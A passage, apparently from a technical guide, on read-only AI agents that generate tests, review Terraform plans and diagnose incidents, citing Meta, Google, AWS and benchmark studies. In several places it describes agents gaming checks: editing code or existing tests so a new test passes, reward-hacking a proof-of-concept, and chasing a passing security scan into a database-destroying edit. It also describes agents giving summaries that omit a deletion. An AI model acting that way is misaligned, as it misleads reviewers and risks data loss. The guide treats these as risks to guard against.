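The agent stays read-only because it writes only in the disposable copy, and a person decides whether to accept the test. The agent could still mislead that person by editing the application or an older test until the new test gives the desired result. Google limits this risk in an agent that writes tests for reported bugs by restricting its editing tool to test files (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*). Even so, 11% of the patches that seemed to succeed had changed an existing test,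 so the step that hands over the test should also reject any patch that changes existing tests.

### The oracle problem

The shop's pricing function contains a mistake:

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The first line of the calculation should use `>=`. As written, an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. An agent might propose either of these tests:

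```
def test_from_code():
    assert price(100) == 100

def test_from_rule():
    assert price(100) == 90
```

If an agent works out the expected value from the buggy code, its test will pass today and fail when somebody fixes the function. That person will then have to find out whether the fix or the test is wrong. If the agent works from the shop's discount rule instead, its test will fail today and expose the bug.

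In testing, an oracle is whatever determines the right answer, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Agents still face this problem despite their progress in testing, which Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute to checkable output. Running a test shows whether it builds and passes, but not whether the price it expects should be $100 or $90.

Many systems discard every generated test that fails, because the cause is more often a mistake in the test than a bug in the code. In the shop's case, this rule would discard the correct test and keep the incorrect one.

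Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They sort tests into four kinds by running each one on the faulty code and on the corrected code:

| Assertion | Faulty code | Corrected code | Kind of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `price(100) == 90` | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| `price(100) == 100` | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
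| `price(200) == 180` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `price(200) == 190` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

In one study, researchers took 145 merged pull requests from three open-source Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote tests for the changed lines without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others missed the planted fault but might still catch a different one.

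The usual rule of keeping only tests that pass would have discarded all the fault-revealing tests. Of the tests it would have kept, 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas enforced the fault. Every change in the experiment had a fault planted in it, so these percentages would be much lower across a team's ordinary changes, most of which work.

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of fault-enforcing tests required an error of some kind, compared with 3% to 9% of fault-revealing tests. A reviewer with little time could start with the tests that require an ordinary call to fail.

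### Where the expected value can come from

Agents can pick up some of the intended behaviour from names and comments. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models on code from 24 Java projects and found that the models' oracles mostly captured what the code did rather than what it was supposed to do. The models performed up to 15.4% better when the tests used names chosen by developers instead of machine-generated ones.

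A written requirement is a better source of expected results. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested five models on ten real bugs, giving them a plain-language requirement for each bug but no source code. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the faulty programs. However, the researchers wrote each requirement from the developers' fix, so it covered exactly the behaviour that the bug affected. A real ticket might say "10% off orders over $100", which leaves it unclear whether an order of exactly $100 gets the discount, or even supports the faulty code.

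Generated tests may miss faults even when the model has a clear specification. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that generated tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in LLM-written programs, although the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which oracles rejected correct code because the model lacked context or chose a needlessly complicated comparison.

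Neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive, so an agent should report where it got each expected value. A reviewer can check "Expects $90, from the discount rule in the linked ticket" against the ticket, and can tell from "Expects $100, because the function returns that now" that nobody has confirmed the price.

### Why full coverage can detect nothing

Before accepting a test, a team also wants to know whether it adds anything. The most common measure is line coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. This test gives the pricing function full coverage:

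```
def test_price():
    price(50)
    price(200)
```

The two calls run every line, but the test has no assertion, so it can fail only if the function crashes. Asserting that the results are 50 and 180 makes the test much more useful, although coverage stays at 100%. The improved test still misses the bug because it never tries an order of exactly $100.

Missing inputs like this one are common. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) looked at defects that working generated tests missed, and attributed about 75% of the misses to the lack of a specific input needed to trigger the defect.

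Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests can detect faults. A tool plants one small fault at a time and runs the tests against each altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

| Planted change | Test without assertions | Test with two assertions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | Survives | Killed |
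| `> 100` becomes `> 300` | Survives | Killed |
| The last line returns 0 | Survives | Killed |
| `> 100` becomes `>= 100` | Survives | Survives |

Both tests have 100% coverage, but their mutation scores are 0% and 75%. The engineer can see from the surviving mutant that no test checks the boundary.

Mutation testing doesn't solve the oracle problem, though. The last mutant in the table is the corrected function. `test_from_code`, which asserts that a $100 order costs $100, passes on the current code and fails on that mutant, so adding it would raise the score to 100%. The score measures how well tests detect changes in the current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

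### Meta's TestGen-LLM

Meta was early to use generated tests on a large scale. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which the company tried out on its Instagram and Facebook apps in late 2023. The system kept a new test only if it built, passed five times in a row and ran lines that no existing test ran. An engineer then decided whether to accept the test.

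| Stage | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A new test built | 75% of test classes |
| A new test built and passed every run | 57% of test classes |
| A new test built, passed and raised coverage | 25% of test classes |
| Engineers accepted the proposed test | 73% of tests |

A test class is a file of related tests, and the first three rows count classes for which the system produced at least one such test. Those rows come from an experiment with 86 classes, and the last row comes from later use. The paper's summary presents the first three figures as shares of individual tests, which makes the system sound far more reliable than it was. Only about 4% of attempts, or one in 25, produced a test that got through all three filters. This low success rate was tolerable because engineers never saw the failed attempts.

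The 73% also seems to leave out proposals that nobody reviewed. Over three events, engineers accepted 196 of the 339 tests that TestGen-LLM submitted, or 58%. Most of the gap between 73% and 58% comes from 61 tests that received no review. Engineers rejected two tests for having no assertion, although both had raised coverage, like the example above. They also rejected a test of a trivial function.

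### Starting from a fault

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta's next system, ACH, works. ACH starts with a description of something that could go wrong, such as an earlier privacy fault. One model plants a similar fault in a piece of code, creating a mutant. Another step discards mutants that behave exactly like the original code, since no test could distinguish them from it. A model then writes a test that passes on the current code and fails on the mutant.

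In some of the discarded mutants, the model had planted no fault and had only added a comment saying that it had. The comment often caused the model that checked for equivalence to wrongly judge the two versions different. When Meta deleted the added comments before the check and used a simple comparison to remove identical copies, the check's recall rose from 47% to 96%.

ACH examined 10,795 classes (units of application code), planted 4,660 faults that it judged usable and produced 571 tests. Nearly half of the tests, 277, added no line coverage. TestGen-LLM would have discarded them, even though each caught a fault that no existing test caught. ACH's tests caught 15% of the planted faults, compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's, but the comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests to catch those faults.

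Engineers accepted 73% of the ACH tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, the concern that had prompted the tests. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp's 56%. Foster and colleagues suggest that the two teams may simply have different cultures. If so, a team can't use another team's acceptance rate to predict how good the tests would be for its own project.

### Asking whether a change was intended

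TestGen-LLM and ACH produce what Meta calls hardening tests, which pass now and guard against later mistakes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes catching tests, which pass on the code before a proposed change and fail on the code after it, so they can reveal a fault before the merge.

The old version of the code acts as the oracle. Suppose the shop's function used `>=` and a pull request changed it to `>`. A test written for the old version would expect $90 for a $100 order and fail on the new one. The failure proves only that the behaviour changed, which may have been the purpose of the pull request. If the bug predates the pull request, the comparison would not reveal it.

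To find such differences, Meta's most successful method has a model infer the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code, then list ways the work could go wrong. It plants those faults in the old version, writes tests that catch them and runs the tests on the new version. At least one test failed on the new version in 7.9% of the changes for which the method produced tests. The rate was 3.6% for TestGen-LLM and 1.6% for ACH, which wrote their tests without seeing the change.

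Most of these failures were false alarms, for example because the test depended on internal details of the code. Automated checks and human reviewers filtered them, and Meta then contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real problem, and four of the eight problems would have caused serious failures in production.

Meta described the difference in behaviour to the engineer and asked whether it was expected. Engineers did not have to debug a test to answer, which makes a success rate of one in five more tolerable. The shop's agent could ask, "An order of exactly $100 used to cost $90 and now costs $100. Is that intended?" Meta's engineers dismissed false alarms within a few minutes. If each of the 41 answers took five minutes, engineers spent about 26 minutes per confirmed problem, not counting the time Meta spent on screening.

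The same question could help with fault-enforcing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues found that in 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the pull request had introduced the faulty behaviour that the test accepted. Running each proposed test on the old code as well would therefore flag most of those faults, along with many changes that the engineer intended.

### Tests that reproduce a reported bug

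A bug report can also supply the missing oracle. For example, a customer's complaint that a $100 order got no discount identifies the wrong result and probably indicates the right one. The agent can then try to write a bug-reproducing test, which fails while the bug is present and passes once someone fixes it.

*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) reports that LIBRO, an early system, wrote tests that reproduced 33.5% of the bugs in a well-known collection from open-source Java projects. Cheng and colleagues adapted LIBRO to Google's code and tried it on 80 bugs that the company's engineers had reported and fixed. It reproduced only 10%, mostly because its tests didn't build and it couldn't repair them. Google's own agent, which can search the code and run and revise its tests, reproduced 28%.

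Google's agent produced a failing test for 85% of the bugs, but for about two-thirds of those bugs, none of its failing tests passed after the real fix. These tests failed for some reason other than the bug, such as a mistake in setting up the data. In ordinary use the fix doesn't exist yet, so the engineer has to read the failure message and judge whether it matches the bug report.

Google's automated repair system produced a working fix for 17 of 23 bugs when it had a successful generated test, compared with 13 without one. This is an upper bound on the benefit, because the researchers had used the real fixes to identify bugs with valid tests.

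A reviewing agent could support its findings in the same way. *AnyPoC* (2026) argues that a runnable demonstration of a suspected bug is much easier for people to verify than a written explanation. It also lists reward hacking as a challenge, where a model may satisfy the check without doing the job. For example, the agent could write a test that fails no matter what the application does. Engineers should therefore check that the failure comes from the application's code.

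### What too many weak tests cost

Generating a test takes little effort, but a team has to run and maintain every test it accepts. If a team accepts 2,000 generated tests that take 0.3 seconds each, they add ten minutes to every CI run. At 50 runs a day, that is more than eight hours of machine time. Running the tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the machine time.

Maintaining the tests can take more work. Becker and colleagues estimate that a hardening test will fail on roughly 1% of the changes it runs against. If 30 generated tests cover the code that a change affects, that is about three failures for every ten changes. Some failures will be caused by real bugs, but many will be caused by intended changes, and an engineer will then have to update or delete the test. If the test has a vague name and an unexplained expected value, the engineer may struggle to tell whether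 the failure is a bug or an intended change.

Weak tests can also make code look safer than it is. A reviewer who sees 100% coverage may read a change less carefully, and an engineer who finds a test for a strange result may assume somebody intended it. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history they examined, partly because a test's result rarely changes until somebody rewrites the code. It is more worrying that the developers' own tests later exposed only 6% to 8% of those faults in Qiskit and pandas, though they exposed 36% in SciPy.

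A team can limit these drawbacks by accepting a generated test only if it kills a mutant that no existing test kills and a person has confirmed the expected value. It can also use some tests without keeping them. Meta's catching tests add nothing to later builds, because engineers either fix the change or discard the test.

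## How can an agent suggest infrastructure changes without applying them?

An agent relies on a preview to suggest infrastructure changes. It can run a new test in a disposable copy of the code, but it can't easily make a disposable copy of a live database full of customers' orders. Terraform, the IaC tool that the online shop uses, has one command that computes what a change would do (`terraform plan`) and another that carries it out (`terraform apply`). A read-only agent may use the results of `terraform plan` but must have no way to run `terraform apply`.

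### Plan and apply

HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, explains planning in its manual page *terraform plan command*. Terraform looks up the existing servers, databases and other resources, compares them with the text files, and lists the actions that would make the two match. Planning doesn't alter any of the resources. Terraform uses a state file to track which real resource belongs to which block of text.

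An agent can edit a Terraform file in a throwaway copy, get a plan for the edited version, and attach the plan to its proposal without applying it. The reviewer sees both the changed lines and their predicted effect.

The agent's plan can go out of date. If a colleague resizes a server after the agent creates the plan, applying the change may do something different, so HashiCorp advises checking a final plan just before applying it. Terraform can save that plan to a file and later make only the changes in it. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when it applies a saved plan, so the team has to add an approval step before applying one.

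HCP Terraform, a hosted service, can start a plan-and-apply run whenever new commits reach a chosen branch. According to HashiCorp, a standard run waits for a person to confirm it unless the team has chosen automatic applying. For teams that have, the merge is the last chance to object to a change.

### One line that replaces a database

Suppose an agent notices that the shop's orders database has no encryption, and proposes one extra line:

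```
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   engine            = "postgres"
   instance_class    = "db.t3.medium"
+  storage_encrypted = true
 }
```

The edit looks like a harmless improvement. The plan, shortened here, looks much worse:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders.example.com:5432" -> (known after apply)
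      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform can't turn on this kind of encryption for an existing database. It would delete the old database and create an encrypted one, which would be empty because Terraform manages the database server and not the orders stored in it.

The example is based on a real case from HashiCorp's forum, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. A user added the same line to the configuration for a PostgreSQL database, saw in the plan that Terraform would destroy the database, and asked how to add encryption without losing it.

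Engineers can't reliably tell which edits are dangerous by reading them. HashiCorp's *Upgrade RDS major version*, a tutorial on Amazon's managed databases, explains that Terraform can change the version of the database software in place, but changing the "family" of a group of database settings destroys and recreates the group, which is the opposite of what many people would guess.

A plan can also contain changes that aren't in the pull request. Another forum user, in *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, reported that a minor change unrelated to the database had produced a plan to replace it. The only cause the user could find was the encryption setting going from false to true. A new default in a shared module might change that setting. Someone who reviewed only the diff would have had no reason to check the database.

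### What to read in the plan

The last line of the plan is easy to misread. Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one destruction, so the line includes "0 to change". In a long plan, a reviewer should search for `-/+`, "forces replacement" and plain deletions, then check whether each affected resource holds data. Replacing the orders database loses the orders, while replacing a web server may cause a short outage.

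The words "(known after apply)" mark values that Terraform can't predict. Here they mark the database's address, so the reviewer can't tell from the plan whether the application will still be able to connect to its database.

Terraform can also print the plan in JSON, a format for programs to read. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* includes a replacement in this form, with the actions `["delete","create"]` and the reason `replace_because_cannot_update`. A few lines of ordinary code can search for those values, so a team doesn't have to depend on a language model to notice a deletion. The agent is more useful for explaining the consequences and suggesting an alternative:

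> Adding `storage_encrypted = true` would delete the orders database and create an empty one. The plan run at 10:40 today on the current branch shows 1 to add, 0 to change and 1 to destroy. To keep the orders, someone would have to make an encrypted copy of a snapshot, restore a new database from it and switch the application over. I couldn't check whether a recent backup exists or how long the shop can stop taking orders.

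This comment puts the deletion first and identifies the plan it came from. A comment such as "Enables encryption for the orders database" would describe the diff accurately but omit the deletion, which the reviewer needs to know about. The agent shouldn't offer the one-line patch here either, but it could open an issue that describes the migration.

### Checks before a person looks

A team can run several automatic checks on an infrastructure proposal before anyone reads it. The encryption edit does well on most of them.

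| Check | What it examines | Result for the encryption edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | Whether Terraform can read the files | Passes |
| Plan | Whether Terraform can work out the necessary actions | Succeeds, and lists the replacement |
| Policy rules | Whether resources follow the team's rules, such as "encrypt every database" | Passes |
| Security scan | Whether the files contain known risky settings | Passes, although the old version failed |
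| Cost estimate | How the bill would change | About the same |

The security scan can lead an agent to make the edit. Datadog, a monitoring company, documents a scanning rule against unencrypted databases, and one of its examples of compliant code contains the line `storage_encrypted = true`. That is good advice for a new database, but a scan of the text doesn't check whether a database with three years of orders already exists. An agent that keeps revising its proposal until the scan passes could easily add this line.

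Policy rules and cost estimates can miss the problem for a different reason. HashiCorp says its Sentinel policy tool and its cost estimates use the part of the plan that describes the resources as they will be after the change. The shop will then have one encrypted database of the same size, which meets the policy and costs about the same. The deletion appears in a separate list of resource changes. A team can write a rule for that list too, such as one that rejects any plan that deletes a database unless a named engineer has agreed.

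No check in the table shows whether the change is what the team intended. Replacing the database may be the quickest way to encrypt it if it holds only test data, but the plan looks the same if it holds data the team needs. Similarly, if a ticket asks for the accountants to have access to the reporting database and the agent gives them access to the orders database instead, the edit could still be valid, comply with every rule and cost nothing. The agent can make such a mistake easier to spot by quoting the request beside the plan, just as it should give the source of an expected value in a test.

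### Why planning needs credentials, and what they expose

An agent that has only the text files can produce a plan that is worse than none, because Terraform plans to create everything from scratch when the state file is missing or empty. For the shop's database, the last line would then be "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", and the plan would not show that the existing database will be replaced. A useful plan needs the real state file and credentials to look up the real resources. Terraform has an option to skip the lookup, but HashiCorp warns that this can make the plan incomplete or incorrect.

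These credentials can be mostly read-only, but Terraform normally locks the state during planning to keep two people from working on it at once. Depending on where the team stores its state, the planning job may need permission to write the lock. Turning off locking removes the need for this permission, but is dangerous if somebody else runs Terraform at the same time.

The bigger risk is what the job can read. Plan files can hold the same passwords and tokens as state files, according to HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration*. Engineers can mark a value as sensitive, but this hides it only on the screen. In HashiCorp's tutorial, a variable with the value `TOPSECRET` appears as "(sensitive value)" in the printed plan and in plain text in the saved one. The saved plan also includes a copy of the earlier state. An agent should therefore never attach the plan file to a pull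 request. The printed version is safer, but it can still reveal a secret that nobody marked.

Since version 1.11, Terraform has offered ways to keep secrets out of its state and plan files. HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* describes how to pass a password to a new database without storing it in either file. Configurations that don't use this feature still store their secrets, and HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* still advises treating state as sensitive.

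A team can keep the credentials and the secrets away from the agent by splitting the work, as with the two-job review described earlier. A fixed program runs the plan and gives the agent only the actions and the names of the affected resources and changed settings. The agent could still warn about the database, though without values it couldn't tell whether a memory limit had doubled or halved. The team could add back values it knows are harmless.

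Terraform uses plug-ins called providers to work with particular cloud services, and it installs the ones named in the configuration before planning. If a pull request names a malicious provider, that provider's code could run with the planning job's credentials. The job should therefore accept only providers that the team has approved.

### How accurate are models at writing infrastructure code?

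IaC-Eval (Kon et al., 2024) was the first benchmark for this task. It gave models a plain-language description and checked whether the Terraform they wrote was valid and matched the description's intent. According to *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4 solved only 19.36% of the problems on its first attempt. Worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and further turns of conversation helped little. Letting the model retrieve relevant documentation helped most, which is encouraging for agents because they can look things up. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is mainly of historical interest.

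*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports much higher figures on the same problems. It tested IaCGen, a system that returns errors to the model and lets it try again. With Claude 3.5, 79.7% of the answers were valid in the first round and all were valid by the seventh, after an average of 1.58 rounds. However, this test checked only syntax, so the results don't show that accuracy quadrupled in a year. On the paper's own benchmark, which uses AWS's CloudFormation language and has longer problems, every answer was valid by the fifth round, after an average of 2.53. Models are evidently good at repairing faults that a tool reports, but a syntax checker won't flag a valid edit that would delete a database.

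*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) uses a task closer to a read-only agent's work. The model receives an existing code base and an instruction, and returns edits. Unit tests then check things such as permissions and whether the components work together. These tests run on the code, so they probably wouldn't detect that an edit replaces a live database.

The benchmark's pass@k measure counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. This can make an agent look better than it would to a reviewer. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would solve 67% of tasks within five independent attempts, but somebody would have to pick the right answer out of five. Unless an automatic check can do that, the single-attempt success rate is the relevant one.

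Security benchmarks mostly count scanner warnings. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) runs the output of seven models through two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, and includes a feedback loop, which most of the earlier benchmarks it lists lacked. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that such counts are hard to interpret without a human reference. A model that averages eight warnings per resource may write insecure code, but it may also write more infrastructure per file, or the scanner may flag almost everything. If a company's own engineers also average eight on the same scanner, the count is no reason to prefer them to the agent.

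None of these benchmarks measures how well an agent warns people about a plan. A team could test that by running the agent on old pull requests whose plans included a replacement and counting how often its comment mentions the replacement.

### AWS's analysis of code changes

A plan lists what will happen to the resources in one Terraform configuration, but it doesn't identify the programs elsewhere that depend on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that looks for effects on those programs. AWS introduced this feature in preview in mid-2026 as "release readiness review", part of AWS DevOps Agent. AWS's *Document history* records that in November 2026 the feature became Code Change Risk Analysis, still in preview. AWS has since renamed the whole product AWS Ops Agent.

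The agent first indexes a team's repositories, which takes one to two hours according to AWS's *Release management*, and maps how they depend on each other. When a pull request arrives, the agent compares the change with standards the team has written in plain English and looks for programs in other repositories that the change would break. If the shop renamed the storage folder for invoices, the agent might find that the accounting program still uses the old name.

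According to AWS, the agent also uses what it has learned about the live systems to check whether a change would break an alarm, or whether an access policy would stop the new code from working. It uses "deterministic proofs" to assess whether infrastructure changes grant more permissions than the application requires. A proof is stronger evidence than a model's assessment, but this one depends on the agent having accurate information about what the application requires. Earlier documentation limited the access-control checks to CloudFormation, so a team that uses Terraform should confirm that they cover its files.

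The agent can also build, run and test the change in an environment that AWS manages. Teams choose for each branch whether to use this verification testing or only static analysis, which examines the code without running it. AWS suggests static analysis for branches where work is still in progress and verification testing for merges to the main version. The testing is compatible with read-only access because it takes place outside the customer's live systems. But it executes code from the pull request, and AWS documents how to restrict that code's outbound network access. A newly built environment would probably not reveal the shop's problem either, since it contains no old database to lose, so the shop should keep its own check of the Terraform plan.

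The agent posts its findings as comments on the pull request and writes a report with a recommended action. AWS's *What's new* lists the possible values for that action as BLOCK, Deploy with Caution, Standard Deployment, Request Permissions and Insufficient Data. The last two are useful because they let the agent decline to judge a change it can't assess. AWS's guide also included "Safe to Release", a stronger claim than "Standard Deployment", until AWS corrected it in September because the report doesn't use that value. AWS's launch post doesn't give the precision or recall of these reviews.

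Since August 2026, people have been able to ask the agent to act on their AWS accounts and connected services. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and a team has to leave them off to keep the wider product read-only.

The team also has to decide how much the agent may read. AWS lets customers add any permission in its general read-only policy to the agent's role, as well as permission to run data queries and decrypt data. AWS warns that the agent doesn't remove personal information when it summarises data for investigations and chats. For investigating outages, AWS recommends giving each on-call team its own agent space, limited to the accounts relevant to its application, and keeping production separate from test systems. An agent that comments on pull requests may need tighter limits, because people without access to production can read its comments.

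## How well do agents find related incidents and likely causes?

If a faulty change gets past the reviewers, the tests and the infrastructure plan, a read-only agent can still help the on-call engineer work out what broke. It can list similar past incidents, gather evidence about the current one (recent deployments, logs and service owners), and propose a cause. These tasks get harder in that order. An engineer can check the past incidents and the evidence by opening the links, but often nobody can confirm a cause until a fix works.

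Suppose the online shop deploys its new 20-megabyte upload limit at 18:10, but nobody has confirmed the Terraform run that gives the server more memory. At 18:40 several customers upload large invoices at once, the server runs out of memory and restarts, and an alert goes off: "Invoice uploads failing with error 502." (A 502 means that the proxy got no valid reply from the application behind it.)

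### Finding similar incidents

Engineers rarely describe the same fault in the same words, so the agent has to search old reports by meaning. An embedding model turns each report into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The agent turns the alert into a vector too and fetches the reports whose vectors are closest. It then re-ranks them using the affected services, the date and the components those services depend on.

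In this simplified example, the agent adds 0.1 to the text similarity if the incident affected the same service, 0.1 if it happened in the past year, and 0.3 if it involved a component that is behaving abnormally now.

| Past incident | Recorded cause | Text similarity | Added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Email importer keeps restarting", five months ago | Large attachments used up the server's memory | 0.65 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
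| "Invoice uploads fail with error 502", three years ago | Expired certificate on the proxy | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| "Product photos fail to upload", last month | Full disk | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The report worded almost exactly like the alert is about the certificate incident, which had a different cause. The importer's report doesn't mention the website, but the importer runs on the same server, which is short of memory again. Re-ranking adds 0.3 to a report's score for a shared component, which puts the importer's report narrowly first. If it added only 0.2, the certificate report would rank first. The agent should therefore show both reports, with links, and suggest a check that would distinguish between the two causes. Here it can look up when the certificate expires.

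Company jargon makes related incidents harder to find. Papapanagiotou's *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP* (SREcon 2025) proposes combining embeddings and a re-ranker with a glossary of the organisation's own terms. The search also depends on someone having written the incident reports. *Shift-AI* (June 2026), from the carmaker's software company Mercedes-Benz.io, points out that agents can't see anything that exists only in chat threads or people's heads.

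### Gathering the evidence

Papapanagiotou also proposed a "context card" that the agent would assemble in under 30 seconds. It would list the affected service and region, the person on call, the last deployment, recent configuration changes and the requests that fail most. Engineers and agents would call the same tools, so an engineer could repeat any of the agent's searches. The agent would be read-only by default, and any change would require a preview, a reason, a linked ticket and a person's confirmation.

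The proposal sets targets for the agent, as teams do for a service's uptime. The agent should produce its first hypothesis within 30 seconds and cite a source for every claim, and people should rate its help as useful at least 70% of the time. These targets are not measured results. People may also rate the agent's help differently during an outage than a week later, when the team knows what was wrong.

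Mercedes-Benz.io's agent does a similar initial investigation. It reads the alert, compares recent deployments and configuration changes, searches the logs and past incidents, and returns ranked hypotheses, each with evidence and a confidence level. In one case, a program kept crashing and restarting, and the agent connected the pattern of restarts with the application's logs much faster than a person could have by checking the dashboards one at a time.

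In another case, the agent produced a plausible analysis of the wrong service. The fault was in a second service that the first had recently started to depend on, and nobody had added this dependency to the information the agent worked from. More careful reasoning might not have helped, because the agent had no way to find the second service.

AWS gives a similar warning about its own investigating agent, which can miss the cause if it lacks access to a critical account. The shop's agent would need to see the Terraform runs as well as the deployments, or it would find the new upload limit but not the missing memory. But broad access gives an agent more combinations of resources to consider, and AWS says a central monitoring account would bias investigations towards that account's main application. An agent should list the sources it couldn't reach beside its hypotheses, so that the engineer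 knows where else to look.

### Naming the cause

Most published measurements concern the hardest output, the proposed cause. The best-known benchmark, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), contains 335 failures from systems at a bank, a telecoms operator and an online market. It includes over 68 GB of logs, performance metrics and traces, which record a request's path through the services. The agent gets a half-hour window and has to identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the starting time. It scores a point only if every requested answer is correct, with the time accurate to within a minute.

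Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, work through a case from the telecoms system. Connections to two databases spiked briefly at about 04:01, two host machines had busy processors, and two containers were responding slowly. Overall service didn't degrade until 04:19, so the database spikes came too early to be the cause. One container's processor had been unusually busy since 04:19, while another container on the same host was fine. A fault in the host would have affected both, so the fault was in the container.

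When Microsoft released the benchmark in January 2025, the best agent solved 11.34% of the cases. That figure is out of date, though people still quote it. The table below adds results from *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) and LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard*. Microsoft built RCA-Agent for the benchmark.

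| Agent | Model | Fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RCA-Agent (January 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| RCA-Agent (February 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% |
| RCA-Agent (July 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 22% |
| Not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |
| RCAFlow (2026) | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% |
| EviRCA (September 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% |

The 22% and 39% are averages of the scores for the three systems, weighted by the number of cases. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure is the least certain, because it comes from a site that collects scores from elsewhere and lists only that model.

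The best agents used to solve about one case in nine and now solve more than two in five. Some of the remaining failures are partly correct, since EviRCA got 56% of the individual answers right. The benchmark is easier than a real outage in some ways, because it tells the agent which half-hour to examine. EviRCA also relies on knowing the number of faults and having a closed list of possible components and reasons.

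Scores vary widely on other tests. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reports that frontier models scored below 50% at diagnosing incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running containers. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), OpenAI's Codex ranked the right component first in 77.2% of 90 cases, compared with 43.3% for RCA-Agent and 38.9% for a simple statistical rule. Naming only the component is easier than most OpenRCA tasks.

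A team shouldn't choose an agent by its overall score, because performance depends heavily on the system being investigated. EviRCA solved 62.7% of the telecoms cases but only 29.7% of the market cases. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) makes the same criticism of three families of benchmarks, whose combined rankings engineers often treat as advice for their own systems.

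### Free search or prepared evidence

Researchers disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. RCA-Agent writes its own code to search the raw data. In EviRCA, ordinary programs find the anomalies first, and the model gets only short summaries and a few read-only tools. Wang and colleagues conclude that free exploration isn't necessary for this task. EviRCA used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than RCA-Agent.

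In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* and *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), by contrast, general agents that could investigate freely beat agents built specifically to find causes. These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' result if RCA-Agent is a weak example of free search. *Beyond Fault Localization* notes that RCA-Agent commits to an answer as soon as it can produce one. Wang and colleagues didn't compare EviRCA with a good general agent such as Codex, so their result doesn't settle which approach is better.

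Knowledge of the particular system matters in either design. RCAFlow's score falls from 39% to 12% without its written troubleshooting knowledge. Gopal and Krishnan had a model compare failed investigations with the known causes and extract rules for telling faults apart. They then tried the rules on 78 cases from a sister deployment, and the number solved rose from 11 to 28. With rules written from only the fault names and the list of metrics, the number was 15, although that comparison is less certain statistically. A team may therefore be able to improve its agent considerably by recording the evidence for each diagnosis as well as the cause.

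General advice can make an agent worse. Deleting an instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly raised the number of cases Gopal and Krishnan's agent solved from 11 to 19. Although causes come before effects, the researchers suggest that the first minutes of a window often still contain traces of the previous fault. This was a single run, but the telecoms case also had early, irrelevant anomalies, in the form of database spikes at 04:01.

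### Where the 71.2% comes from

Kim and colleagues ran RCA-Agent on all 335 OpenRCA cases with each of five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. In 1,193 of them (71.2%), the agent interpreted the data in a way that the values didn't support. Augment Code, which sells a platform for agents, cites this result as "71.2% interpretation hallucination" in its guide to automating incident response.

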